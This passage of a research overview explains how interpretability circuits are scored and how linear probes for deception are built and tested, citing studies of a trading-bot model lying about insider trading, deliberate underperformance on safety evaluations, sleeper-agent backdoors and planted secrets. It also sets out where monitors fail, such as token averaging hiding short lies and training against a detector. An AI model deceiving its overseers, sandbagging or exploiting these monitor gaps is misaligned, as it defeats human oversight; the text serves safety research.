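Similarly, zeroing some neurons might stop a model from lying because it can no longer follow the conversation. One safeguard is to measure what else the intervention changes. Barez and colleagues define specificity as the size of the effect on the target behaviour divided by the summed effects on all the behaviours tested, including the target. If an ablation lowers a lying score by 6 points and arithmetic and translation scores by 3 points each, its specificity is 6/12, or 0.5. This value depends on which other behaviours the researchers test.

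### Whether a part is enough by itself

To test whether a circuit *C* suffices for a behaviour, researchers let it run normally and ablate everything else. Faithfulness compares the result with the full model *M*:

faithfulness = (*m*(*C*) − *m*(∅)) / (*m*(*M*) − *m*(∅))

Here *m* is a score on the task, such as how strongly the model prefers the right answer to a wrong one, and ∅ is the network with everything ablated. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) uses this formula with mean ablation. Subtracting *m*(∅) removes the part of the score that the ablated network still gets from the general format of the task. If the full model scores 3.5, the ablated network 0.5 and the circuit 2.9, faithfulness is (2.9 − 0.5)/(3.5 − 0.5) = 0.8.

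The faithfulness score can be below 0 or above 1. Suppose some of a model's components add 4 points to its preference for the right answer, the others subtract 1, and the ablated network's preference is 0. The full model's preference is then 3, and a circuit with only the helpful components has a faithfulness of 4/3. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports values much lower and much higher than 1 for the small model Pythia-70M. A circuit can also score exactly 1 by accident, if it omits a helpful component and a harmful one whose effects cancel out.

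In the best-known test case, GPT-2 small, an early language model, reads that Mary and John went to the store and that John gave a drink to someone, and should continue with "Mary". Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced a circuit for this task. The full model preferred the right name by 3.56 points on average, and the circuit's score differed from that by 0.46, so the circuit achieved 87% of the model's performance. They calculated this percentage without subtracting the score of the ablated network. The result is good by the field's standards. Barez and colleagues write that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in a behaviour and is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once.

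Averages also don't show which prompts a circuit gets right. If a model fails on 10 prompts out of 100 and the circuit fails on a different 10, their accuracy is identical, but the circuit explains none of the model's mistakes. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) examined whether circuits reproduce the full model's errors. On the name task, large gaps remained even under optimal ablation, which replaces each component outside the circuit with a constant tuned to bring the circuit's output as close as possible to the model's. This is a serious limitation for targeted interpretability, since researchers usually want to explain the model's failures.

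### A perfect score with a part missing

Consider a network with two components, *a* and *b*, whose output is max(*a*, *b*). Suppose both equal 1 on some prompt, and researchers overlook *b* and propose the circuit *C* = {*a*}.

The full model outputs max(1, 1) = 1. With *b* ablated to zero, the circuit outputs max(1, 0) = 1, and with everything ablated the output is 0. Faithfulness is therefore (1 − 0)/(1 − 0) = 1, a perfect score. But if *a* is removed, the circuit outputs 0, while the full model still outputs max(0, 1) = 1. If the output were a lie, switching off *a* would not prevent it.

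Wang and colleagues designed their definition of completeness to catch this. They require that for every subset *K* of the circuit, the difference

|*F*(*C* without *K*) − *F*(*M* without *K*)|

should be small, where *F* is the average score on the task. A complete circuit resembles the model when both are intact and continues to resemble it when both suffer the same damage. In the example, choosing *K* = {*a*} gives |0 − 1| = 1, the largest gap possible.

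As a shortcut, many researchers ablate the whole circuit once and measure how much of the behaviour survives. Marks and colleagues do this by applying the faithfulness formula to everything outside the circuit. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) defines a perfect circuit as one that scores 1 for faithfulness and 0 on this second measure. The shortcut reveals that *b* is missing from the circuit, because *b* by itself still scores 1.

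The shortcut can also miss components, but in a different case. Suppose the output is min(*a*, *b*), so the network needs both components. Removing only *a* brings the output to 0, so the circuit {*a*} gets the ideal score on the shortcut although it contains only half the mechanism. Faithfulness reveals the omission because *a* has no effect without *b*. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) derives the general rule that the smallest circuit with perfect faithfulness needs only one of two branches when either would suffice, while the smallest with a perfect score on the shortcut needs only one when the model requires both.

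Most of the usual search methods make the problem worse because they start from a normal run and damage one component at a time. In the max network, damaging only *a* or only *b* doesn't change the output, so both look irrelevant. A search in the opposite direction starts from a damaged run, in which both are 0, and restores one component at a time. Restoring either one brings the output back to 1, so this search finds both. In the min network, only the first kind of search finds them, because damaging either one changes the output but restoring just one does not. Chen and colleagues therefore combine the two directions. In their experiments, the either-or connections typically joined backup paths for the same function.

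Wang's full definition avoids both blind spots, but it is impossible to check exhaustively in all but small circuits, because a circuit with 25 parts has more than 33 million subsets. Wang and colleagues tried removing random subsets and whole groups of similar components, and both tests suggested that their circuit was complete. They then built subsets one component at a time, each time adding the component whose removal most widened the gap between the circuit and the model. This search found gaps of up to 3.09 points, or 87% of the model's original score, even though the intact circuit reproduced 87% of the model's performance.

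### Networks that compensate for damage

The max network is an exaggerated example, but Wang and colleagues found the same problem in GPT-2 small. They had identified three "name movers", attention heads (separate units within an attention step) that copy the right name to the output. Removing all three together lowered the model's preference for the right name by only 5%. Other heads had taken over the copying, and the researchers selected the eight most influential as backups. They suspected the cause was dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network and so favors networks that still work without them.

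Self-repair also occurs outside that task. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed single attention heads while models read ordinary text. They found self-repair across model sizes and families, though it usually restored only part of what was lost. Self-repair can also happen without a dormant backup. The name task involves two negative heads, which push less against the right name when the name movers are gone. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) attribute 39% of the self-repair on this task to these two heads.

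Dormant backups are hard to find because researchers normally measure a component's importance in the intact network. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that a perfectly dormant backup and an irrelevant component can have the same activations and effects in the intact network, so any score that uses only these facts about each component will rank them equally.

Their remedy is to measure every candidate twice, once in the intact network and once after removing a set *S* of known components:

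growth of *u* = (effect of removing *u* when *S* is gone) − (effect of removing *u* when *S* is present)

In the max network with *S* = {*a*}, the growth of *b* is 1 − 0 = 1, while an irrelevant component scores 0 − 0 = 0.

When Gong and colleagues removed the three name movers on the name task, the preference for the right name fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight known backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When they held the backups at their normal outputs to prevent compensation, the preference dropped by roughly another 0.57. Their method ranked a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with about 67% for the best method that examined only the intact network and 50% for guessing. Adding the eight highest-ranked heads to the primary circuit reduced its incompleteness from 0.47 to 0.24.

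About half of the measured gap therefore remains. A simpler score, which ranks heads only by their effect after the removal, reduced the gap further, to 0.18, but was worse at picking out the known backups. On other mechanisms, the ranking by growth agreed only weakly with direct measurements of repair, with an average rank agreement of 0.12, where 1 is perfect. When Gong and colleagues started by removing other sets of three heads, which caused similar damage, the method did worse than guessing at finding the backups. Researchers must therefore identify a mechanism before the method can find its backups.

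A team that believes it has found a deception circuit should remove it, search the model again, and repeat until the behaviour stops coming back. Further training may still restore the behaviour, which is why relearning is a standard test of whether knowledge has been removed.

### What researchers put in place of the missing part

All these scores depend on what it means to "remove" a component. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes the main options. Zero ablation sets the component's output to zero, which is arbitrary because zero isn't necessarily a neutral state for the model. Mean ablation uses the component's average output over a set of prompts. Resample ablation uses its output on another prompt, and optimal ablation uses the constant that reduces the model's performance least.

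The max network shows how much the choice of ablation method can matter. Suppose the network runs on two equally common prompts, one with *a* = *b* = 1 and one with *a* = *b* = 0, and the circuit {*a*} is tested again. If *b* is always set to zero, the output equals *a* and is right on both prompts. If *b* instead takes its value from a randomly chosen prompt, the output is still right when *a* = 1 but wrong half the time when *a* = 0. The circuit is therefore 100% accurate under zero ablation and 75% accurate under resampling, and only resampling reveals that *b* matters. In Yavuz's experiment the two methods disagreed in the opposite direction, with zero ablation showing an effect that resampling did not.

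Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, argue that there is often no single correct ablation method, because different methods test different things. Mean ablation over prompts from the name task keeps the general information that a name comes next, so it tests only how the circuit picks the name. Zero ablation removes that information too, so it also tests whether the circuit can determine that a name comes next. In their words, "The task cannot be separated from the ablation methodology." Readers therefore need to know the ablation method to interpret a faithfulness score.

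Newer circuits have the same weakness. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) evaluated circuits for a code documentation task by filling in the missing connections with values from an altered prompt. With mean ablation instead, circuits in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.00, while one in Llama-3.2-1B still scored 0.92. This suggests that scores become more fragile as the test cuts more connections. That is a problem because people can only understand small circuits, and testing a smaller circuit means cutting more connections.

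Tests also differ, less visibly, in which connections they keep active. A circuit usually consists of specific connections between components, but many tests keep every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found that keeping these extra connections raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

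### Several explanations that all fit

More than one explanation can pass the same test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to try every possible circuit, and they found 85 that reproduced its behaviour perfectly. Each circuit could be read as a combination of logic gates in about 536 ways on average, which made more than 45,000 explanations. They also started with two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that responded to interventions exactly as each algorithm predicted. They found matches for both algorithms, in 159 places altogether.

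As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several tasks at once reduced the number, at least up to four tasks. This may be grounds for some hope about language models, which use the same neurons for many tasks. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their networks are very different from language models, but they think anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why.

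Part of the problem is again that the explanation can leave out a backup. In the max network, {*a*} and {*b*} are both perfectly faithful, but neither is complete, whereas {*a*, *b*} is. Requiring completeness does not help when the same neurons can be interpreted in several ways.

Two studies from 2026 reach different conclusions about real language models. Makou and colleagues had models copy a token from earlier in a sequence, for example producing D after A B C D … A B C. They varied how common the tokens were, repeated the circuit search three times for each condition, and obtained 75 circuits from five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The circuits differed in structure but were functionally interchangeable. A core shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of circuit performance in every model except the smallest. This suggests the searches yielded different samples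 from one mechanism.

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) examined how an auditor's report would vary with seven choices that published work leaves open, including the search method, the type of ablation, the score and the random seed. The experiment used GPT-2 small and the name task. Of 15,840 combinations of choices, 7,561 produced a circuit, and a fixed rule turned each circuit into a short statement about where the behaviour occurs and how widely it is spread. Two statements drawn at random differed 73% of the time. The most common statement (41%) placed the behaviour in the early layers, and the second most common (28%) placed it in the late layers. The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their connections.

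Much of this disagreement comes from circuit size. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and looked only at which layers dominate, the conflict rate fell to 27%, compared with 38% for random circuits. The circuits do contain information, though less than a single diagram would suggest. Mahale also considered whether the circuits were versions of one mechanism, as Makou and colleagues had found, but rejected this because the circuits' functional agreement was barely above chance.

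The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Makou and colleagues kept the method fixed and changed the words in the prompts, whereas Mahale changed the method, including the score that defines success. If Miller and colleagues are right that the ablation is part of the task, Mahale was answering different questions in some of the analyses. Mahale's study also covers only one old model and one task. Still, an auditor who reads that a behaviour is located in the late layers would need to know which settings produced that result.

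Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has one true decomposition. Biologists study cells, organs and whole organisms without asking which level is the real one, and researchers could likewise judge an explanation of a network by what it lets them predict or control. This is reasonable for some purposes, since a monitor that catches lies is no worse if the direction it reads has two good interpretations. But someone who wants to disable a behaviour needs to consider alternative explanations, because one of them may describe a second route to the same output.

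Another of Yavuz's experiments shows how common second routes can be. It followed up a Goodfire demonstration in which removing 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". Yavuz built similar riddles for three smaller models and patched in 12 neurons from a simpler question whose answer was the intermediate step (Simba in the *Lion King* riddle). This made the models prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases, while random neurons never did. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer. Such pairs were more frequent when the model's initial confidence was low, although Yavuz noticed that pattern only after seeing some of the data. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) likewise notes that its statistical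 test of whether a small set of attention heads has an unusual effect does not establish that the set is minimal or unique.

### Testing the explanation and measuring the remainder

Faithfulness and completeness concern a list of components. Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, also tests what researchers say the components do. Suppose they claim that a component encodes only whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural. They replace its activation on a sentence about keys with its activation on a sentence about dogs. Both subjects are plural, so if the claim is right, the model should still use the same verb form. If performance drops, the component also carried information that the explanation left out. Where the explanation treats an activation as irrelevant, researchers can replace it with one from any prompt.

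Causal scrubbing catches the missing backup in the max network when the test includes both prompts. If the explanation mentions only *a*, the value of *b* can come from either prompt, and accuracy falls to 75%. But if *a* and *b* equal 1 on every test prompt, each replacement for *b* is also 1 and the faulty explanation passes. Causal scrubbing is stricter than a single ablation, but it can reveal a hidden component only on prompts where that component would make a difference, and perhaps nobody has written such prompts for a backup to deception.

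Explanations based on sparse autoencoders have a more direct gap, because the features never add up to the whole activation *h*. Researchers measure the remaining error *ε* by the share of unexplained variance, which is the average squared length of *ε* divided by the average squared distance of *h* from its mean. Squaring makes the error seem small. If an autoencoder explains 90% of the variance, the error's typical length is still √0.1, or about 32%, of the activation's typical distance from the mean.

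The other common measure is loss recovery. Researchers feed the reconstructed activation back into the model and see how much of its ability to predict text survives:

recovery = (*L*(reconstructed) − *L*(ablated)) / (*L*(original) − *L*(ablated))

*L* is the prediction loss, so lower is better. With an original loss of 3, an ablated loss of 10 and a reconstructed loss of 3.35, recovery is 95%. The ablated model is such a poor baseline that even a noticeably damaged model can score this high.

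Marks and colleagues tested how much a circuit's performance depends on the autoencoder errors. They traced how Pythia-70M makes verbs agree with their subjects. Fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, whereas it took about 1,500 single neurons to account for half. But the nodes included the autoencoder errors, each of which is a long list of numbers with no interpretation. Removing the errors from the shared list of numbers that runs through the layers severely disrupted the model, while removing those in the attention and neuron steps did less harm. A circuit can therefore be faithful because it includes these uninterpreted errors.

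Researchers can test whether a known behaviour depends on the error *ε* by deleting *ε* and checking whether the behaviour survives. They can't do this for a danger they have not yet seen. If they find nothing alarming among the features, the relevant computation may still be in *ε*.

### What silence is worth

Most searches for dangerous mechanisms will, one hopes, find nothing. How much a developer should relax then depends on the detector's recall *r*, the share of real cases it catches, and its false-positive rate *f*, the share of harmless cases it flags. In terms of odds, the earlier formula for a clean result becomes simpler, because silence multiplies the odds of danger by

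(1 − *r*)/(1 − *f*)

With the same 10% starting risk and 1% false positive rate as before, the risk after no alarm is about 2.2% if the recall is 80%, but about 7.3% if the true recall is only 30%.

The false-positive rate hardly affects these figures, but it largely determines how informative an alarm is. An alarm multiplies the odds by *r*/*f*, which is 80 with 80% recall and 1% false positives, so it raises a probability of 10% to about 90%. If the same detector monitored single conversations and one in 10,000 were deceptive, fewer than 1% of its alarms would be real.

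Developers do not know a detector's recall for real dangers, so they have to estimate it from cases with known answers, usually problems planted on purpose. Suppose a detector finds all 30 planted problems. If it missed a share *q* of such cases, the chance of a perfect run would be (1 − *q*)³⁰, which drops to 5% when *q* is about 9.5%. At 95% confidence, the detector could still be missing nearly one case in ten. Lowering that limit to 1% would take 299 planted cases without a miss.

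The limit applies only to problems of the planted kind. If a real dangerous mechanism has an even chance of resembling the planted ones, and the detector catches 90% of those that do and 10% of those that don't, its overall recall is 50%. Finding nothing then reduces a 10% risk only to about 5.3%. More planted cases would not improve this figure, because they would not show whether the real mechanism resembles them.

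Real dangers also don't have to behave like a random sample. When Wang and colleagues tested their circuit with random subsets, they saw no sign of a serious gap, but a deliberate search for one found a gap of 87%. Training a model against a detector amounts to a deliberate search of this kind.

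## Probes for deception tested on prepared examples

To measure a deception probe's recall, researchers need responses labelled as deceptive or honest. Models rarely deceive people spontaneously, so researchers prepare examples by instructing a model to lie, putting it in a situation where lying gives it an advantage, or training it to hide something. Probes separate lies from honest answers almost perfectly in some of the resulting datasets and do worse than guessing in others. It is also often unclear whether the model in a given example was deceiving anyone.

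### Building a probe

Building a probe starts with contrasting examples. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways to make them, including an influential one from Zou and colleagues. In that method, the same true scientific fact appears twice, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be dishonest. Since the wording of the fact is identical, any difference between the two sets of activations must come from the instruction. Researchers leave out the last five tokens of each fact, presumably because a half-finished sentence could still become a lie, while a nearly complete one is plainly true.

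Next, the researcher chooses a layer, often by training one probe per layer and keeping the one that works best on examples held back from training. This usually selects a layer somewhere in the middle of the network, but it can select a poor one. With the recipe above, it would have picked layer 4 of the 80 layers in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model. Von Klinski and colleagues instead picked layer 22, where the probe did best on a separate set of role-played lies.

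The researcher then fits a direction *w* at that layer. The simplest way is to subtract the average honest activation from the average deceptive one:

*w* = *μ*(deceptive) − *μ*(honest)

Logistic regression instead models the probability that an activation *h* comes from a deceptive example,

*P*(deceptive | *h*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w·h* + *b*))

and adjusts *w* and *b* until the correct labels are as probable as possible. The two methods can give very different directions. Suppose an activation has only two numbers. The first averages 2 in deceptive examples and 1 in honest ones and hardly varies otherwise. The second averages 5 and 1, but swings by 20 depending on the topic. The difference of means is (1, 4), so the topic dominates the score. Logistic regression would learn to rely mostly on the first number. Its flexibility has a cost, because with thousands of numbers per activation it can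 also latch on to accidents of the training set. Researchers limit this by penalising large weights.

A monitor needs one score for the whole response, and the usual solution is to average the token scores over the response's *T* tokens:

*s* = (1/*T*) Σ *w·h*ₜ

Averaging a probe's scores across tokens can hide a short lie. If ten tokens of a 200-token answer score 5 and the others score 0, the average is 0.25, which is lower than if the answer were honest and every token scored 0.3. Some probes avoid this by reading only one token, such as the "No" that follows the question "Did you lie?"

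Finally, researchers set a threshold. They run the probe on the model's responses to ordinary harmless requests and choose the score that 99% of those responses fall below. This fixes the false-positive rate at 1%, but only for text of that kind.

Researchers use AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to compare probes without choosing a threshold. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive response scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. If two deceptive responses score 0.9 and 0.6 and two honest ones score 0.7 and 0.2, the deceptive response scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. A perfect ranking gives 1, guessing gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means the probe tends to score honest responses higher than deceptive ones.

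A probe with a high AUROC can still be a poor alarm. If 5% of honest responses score above every deceptive one and the other 95% score below them all, the AUROC is 0.95, but the probe detects no deceptive responses at a false-positive rate of 1%. If instead 5% of deceptive responses score below every honest one and the other 95% score above them all, the AUROC is again 0.95, but the probe can detect 95% of deceptive responses with no false positives.

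### Insider trading and deliberate failure

In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) built probes for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct from two training sets. One was the set of facts with contrasting instructions. The other was the model's responses to simple role-playing scenarios in which a character has a reason either to tell the truth or to deceive someone.

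They then tested the probes on more realistic deception. In one test, the model acts as a trading bot, receives an inside tip and trades on it against company policy. Its boss later asks whether it had inside information, and the model can lie. In another test, the model deliberately underperforms on a safety evaluation (sandbagging). AUROCs ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. With the threshold set for 1% false positives on unrelated chat, the probe caught 95–99% of the deceptive responses.

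These are impressive numbers for a probe trained on such simple data, but GPT-4o did about as well as the best probes when it was given only the transcripts and asked whether Llama had been deceptive. *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), a summary by Apollo Research, the safety organisation that ran the study, reports this result and adds that the researchers spent more effort refining the probes than the GPT-4o baseline. The tests therefore could not show that a probe finds deception that a careful reader would miss. In the trading test, for example, the tip, the trade and the denial can all be in the transcript.

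The probe may also have responded partly to the subject of deception. It fired far less on ordinary chat than on the test conversations, and one of its common errors was to fire when the model honestly confessed to an earlier deception, though some other errors had no obvious explanation. A probe with a 1% false-positive rate on unrelated chat could therefore have a much higher rate in honest conversations about fraud or secrets.

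Apollo Research tried several variations. A probe on sparse autoencoder features did somewhat worse. Another probe read the activations after researchers had added the question "Was your last response deceptive?" and the answer "No". It was the best at telling deceptive responses from ordinary chat, separating the two almost perfectly. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues considered probes promising for future monitoring, but judged their current performance "insufficient as a robust defence against deception".

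In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) repeated the study at the UK's AI Security Institute and found that the released code didn't set the threshold as the original paper described. The code took the 99th percentile of all individual token scores, when it should have averaged the scores within each response and taken the 99th percentile of those averages. Correcting this lowered recall to 73.2%. It doesn't affect the AUROCs, which don't depend on a threshold.

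For example, suppose 98 ordinary responses have 100 tokens each, all scoring below 1, and two have five tokens each, all scoring 3. The short responses contribute about 0.1% of the tokens, so a threshold set at the 99th percentile of token scores is below 1. Both short responses exceed it, so the real false-positive rate is 2%. Correcting this requires a higher threshold, which causes the probe to miss more lies.

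### Ten thousand alarms for 95 lies

Even with the original figures, a monitor would raise many false alarms. Suppose a model produces a million responses, of which 100 are deceptive. A probe with 95% recall catches 95 of them. With a 1% false-positive rate, it also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 honest responses. Fewer than one in 100 of the resulting 10,094 alarms is real.

With the corrected recall, about 73 alarms would be real, out of nearly the same total number of alarms. To make half of the alarms real at 95% recall, developers would need to cut the false-positive rate to about one in 10,500. To show with 95% confidence that a probe achieves this rate, they would need to test it on about 31,500 honest responses without a false alarm. Those responses would have to resemble the conversations in which the developers plan to use the probe.

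The probe is still useful as a filter. Checking only the flagged responses means reading about 1% of the total and finding 95% of the lies. Suppose a slower check, such as a language model that reads the whole conversation, then confirms 90% of the real alarms and only 1% of the false ones. That leaves about 86 real alarms and 100 false ones, which a small team could investigate. This result assumes that the two checks make different mistakes.

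### Probes that fail on other lies

A probe that has learned to recognise deception should also work on kinds of deception missing from its training set. In 2026, an independent researcher tested this on five open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, using the role-playing, insider-trading and sandbagging examples from the Apollo study. For each model, the researcher trained a probe on each of the three datasets and tested it on the other two. The average AUROC was about 0.9 on held-back examples from the same dataset, but only 0.468 across the 30 tests on a different dataset.

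Probes trained on role-playing and tested on sandbagging had an AUROC of only 0.157 to 0.273, which means they usually ranked deceptive answers as more honest than honest ones. Reversing their scores would have made them fairly good detectors, but knowing that a probe needs reversing requires labelled examples of the new kind. The difference in format may explain part of the failure, since the role-playing examples are free-form dialogues and the sandbagging examples are multiple-choice answers. Within the sandbagging set, probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.99 even on the model with 1 billion parameters, which suggests that a probe can find a shortcut there.

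This result doesn't overturn the original study, since the models were much smaller and Llama 70B had written all the responses. The small models were reading another model's lies, so their activations may not resemble those of a model that is lying itself. The test still shows that a probe's good performance on held-back examples from one dataset is poor evidence that it will perform well on another.

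The same problem appears when models tell their own lies. Liars' Bench, a 2025 benchmark by Kretschmar and colleagues, varies the model's reason for lying and what the lie is about. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained probes on 1,000 examples from another collection and tested them on four of the benchmark's sets. The table gives AUROCs for probes about two-thirds of the way through Mistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model. The last column is for probes trained on half of each test set and tested on the other half. These probes used activations after a question about whether the response was deceptive.

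| Test set | What the model lies about | Logistic probe trained on other lies | Probe trained on the same set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing game | What it is, for example whether it is human | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Gender secret | Whether it knows the user's gender | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Harm-pressure choice | The answer to a hazardous multiple-choice question | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Harm-pressure knowledge report | Whether it knows how to do something hazardous | 0.13 | 0.95 |

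The last column shows that the activations usually contain something that separates the lies from the honest answers, although that could again be a shortcut. A probe trained on other data misses this difference and may even rank the lies and honest answers in reverse. The original benchmark reported 0.12 for a probe on Llama 3.3 70B in the same setting, so the 0.13 is not unique to this experiment. The best layer also varied. At one-fifth of the model's depth, the logistic probe scored 0.64 on the harm-pressure choices, about twice its score deeper in the network, but did worse on the convincing game. More complex probes and sparse autoencoder features brought no consistent improvement. Mixing fabrications, omissions and exaggerations in the training data didn't help either.

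If no single probe works everywhere, developers could match the probe to the type of deception they are concerned about. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) reports that, across 2,000 probes, the design of the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, explained 70.6% of the variation in performance. Choosing the best universal probe raised AUROC by only 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception after seeing the results raised it by 0.108. Experiments on synthetic data suggest that developers could get some of this gain without seeing the results first. Matching probes to types of deception fits the targeted strategy, but developers have to know which type to expect.

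Von Klinski and colleagues investigated what probes learn instead of truth. They had models adopt 15 personas with false beliefs, including a flat-earther and a medieval physician, and collected 8,916 responses. Most of the eight earlier probes they tested separated the personas' false answers from a normal assistant's true ones, with AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94. Because a probe could succeed in this comparison just by recognising the persona instructions, the researchers also put both true and false answers after the same persona instructions. The AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.44 for the probe trained on contrasting instructions, and from 0.90 to 0.33 for a probe that Cooney and colleagues had built around the question "Did you lie?"

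This is partly because many probes fail to distinguish truth from obedience to instructions. In one test, the model had to add 7 and 6 and give the answer in square brackets. The true answer "(13)" broke the formatting rule, while the false answer "[11]" followed it. Seven of the eight earlier probes usually ranked the false answers that followed the rule as more truthful. The eighth did well on this test, but its scores were reversed on some others.

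The researchers then trained a simple linear probe on facts, adding cases in which the system prompt required the wrong answer, so that the true answer was not always the obedient one. The probe scored 0.98 on the personas under both conditions. Better training data can therefore fix a known confusion, but there is evidence that others remain. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three tests for known confusions but scored only 0.17 when the true and false answers shared a persona.

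### Reflex, role-play and changed belief

Von Klinski and colleagues count a false statement by a flat-earth persona as a lie because it contradicts what the same model says as a normal assistant, though others might call it acting. Smith and colleagues argue that such disagreements are the main obstacle to detecting strategic deception, because they leave researchers without examples they can confidently label. Bilal Chughtai worked on both the Smith paper and the Apollo study, whose insider-trading test is one of the examples the Smith paper questions.

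One difficulty is telling strategic deception from reflex. A model trained to give wrong answers whenever the user is called Alice probably has no plan to make Alice believe anything. Similarly, a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden, may understand what its owner will believe, or it may only have learned that whining opens the door. To find out which, an observer could see whether the dog changes tactics when the owner is sceptical. Researchers can vary a model's circumstances in the same way, but many studies don't.

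Role-play is another difficulty. In an example from MASK, a test of model honesty, the system prompt casts the model as a secret-service agent guarding classified documents under the White House, and the President asks whether there has been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that everything was secure, but it also described its own rigid posture and steady gaze, as a novelist would. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who had probably written prompts like this, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. If the model treats the scene as fiction, it may not be trying to deceive anyone. The insider-trading test has the same weakness, because its prompt gives the model an elaborate role as a trading bot called Alpha.

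An apparent lie sometimes comes from conflicting instructions. In an early version of one Liars' Bench set, the user said that a correct answer would help build a bioweapon and a wrong one would prevent harm, and allowed only a one-letter reply. Gemma 3 27B often chose a wrong letter and then explained that it had done so on purpose. A model trying to deceive the user would be unlikely to admit this. Kretschmar and colleagues have since revised the set.

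A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its system prompt that it was Qwen, Alibaba's model. When they later said it could stop role-playing, it usually still claimed to be Qwen. When the system prompt had instead said "Pretend you are Qwen", Gemini went back to identifying itself as Gemini after the same message. The prompt without "Pretend" seems to have changed the model's belief. If so, its false claim was sincere, and anyone who labelled it a lie because Gemini normally knows what it is would be training or testing a detector on an honest answer.

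A model that is lying may also lie about its beliefs, so researchers have to infer them from what it does in other situations. This is easier with animals, because observers can usually assume that an animal wants food, safety or a mate, and then work out what it believes from what it does. With language models, researchers are uncertain about both the goals and the beliefs.

In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues trained "sleeper agent" models to behave badly only when a particular trigger appeared, and the behaviour survived safety training. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic then reported that simple probes could detect when these models were about to misbehave. To build a probe, they asked a model "Are you a helpful AI?", recorded its activations for the answers "yes" and "no", and subtracted one set from the other to get a direction. The probe worked even though the question didn't describe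 the trigger or the bad behaviour.

This was very good news if the sleeper agents were scheming, but Smith and colleagues suspect that they were carrying out a conditioned reflex, and take the probe work as a hint of this. Apollo Research also found that a similar probe worked poorly on its tests, and in the persona experiments of von Klinski and colleagues the original yes-or-no probe had an AUROC of 0.55, close to guessing. The 2024 result therefore shows that a planted trigger can leave a trace that is easy to detect, but we can learn little from it about a model that decides for itself when to deceive.

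### Ways around the labelling problem

Smith and colleagues discuss five workarounds and find none of them sufficient:

- Researchers can look for statements that the model believes to be false, whatever its intentions. Such examples are easier to produce, but someone still has to establish what the model believes, and role-play remains ambiguous.
- They can take labels from the chain of thought. A written plan to deceive is hard to dispute, but a detector tested only on written plans may miss the unwritten ones.
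- They can train a known belief into a model. They then have to check that the model really holds it, which is the original problem again.
- They can study agents doing realistic work, whose actions may contradict their words. Real behaviour has more possible explanations, however, and may contain no strategic deception at all.
- They can hope that detectors trained on simple lies will also catch strategic ones. This may turn out to be true, but without examples nobody can check.

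Their appendix adds a test that doesn't require labelling individual statements. Two equally skilled players compete in a game that rewards lying, and only one of them has a lie detector. If that player wins clearly more than half the time, the detector works, though it could have learned only which roles in the game give players a reason to lie.

Cooney and colleagues combined planted beliefs with labels from the chain of thought. They trained 13 models, based on two 27-billion-parameter versions of Qwen, to reason openly about a secret and deny it in their answers. Some had the planted belief that the user was a woman but answered that they did not know the user's gender. To check that the models had not just memorised a denial, the researchers asked for translations into French, where "I was very pleased" takes a different form for a female speaker. The models with gender secrets used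 the planted belief in 60% of such unfamiliar cases when based on the older version of Qwen and 78% when based on the newer one.

The researchers report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing gives 0.5. They tested 31 models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters on lies that a prompt had asked for, and all four of their detectors did better on more capable models. On the models with planted secrets, the Apollo-style probe dropped from a median of 0.85 to 0.52, and the "Did you lie?" probe from 0.81 to 0.65. A language model that read the chain of thought scored 0.82, but it had an unfair advantage because the researchers had kept only examples in which the reasoning revealed the tested model's belief.

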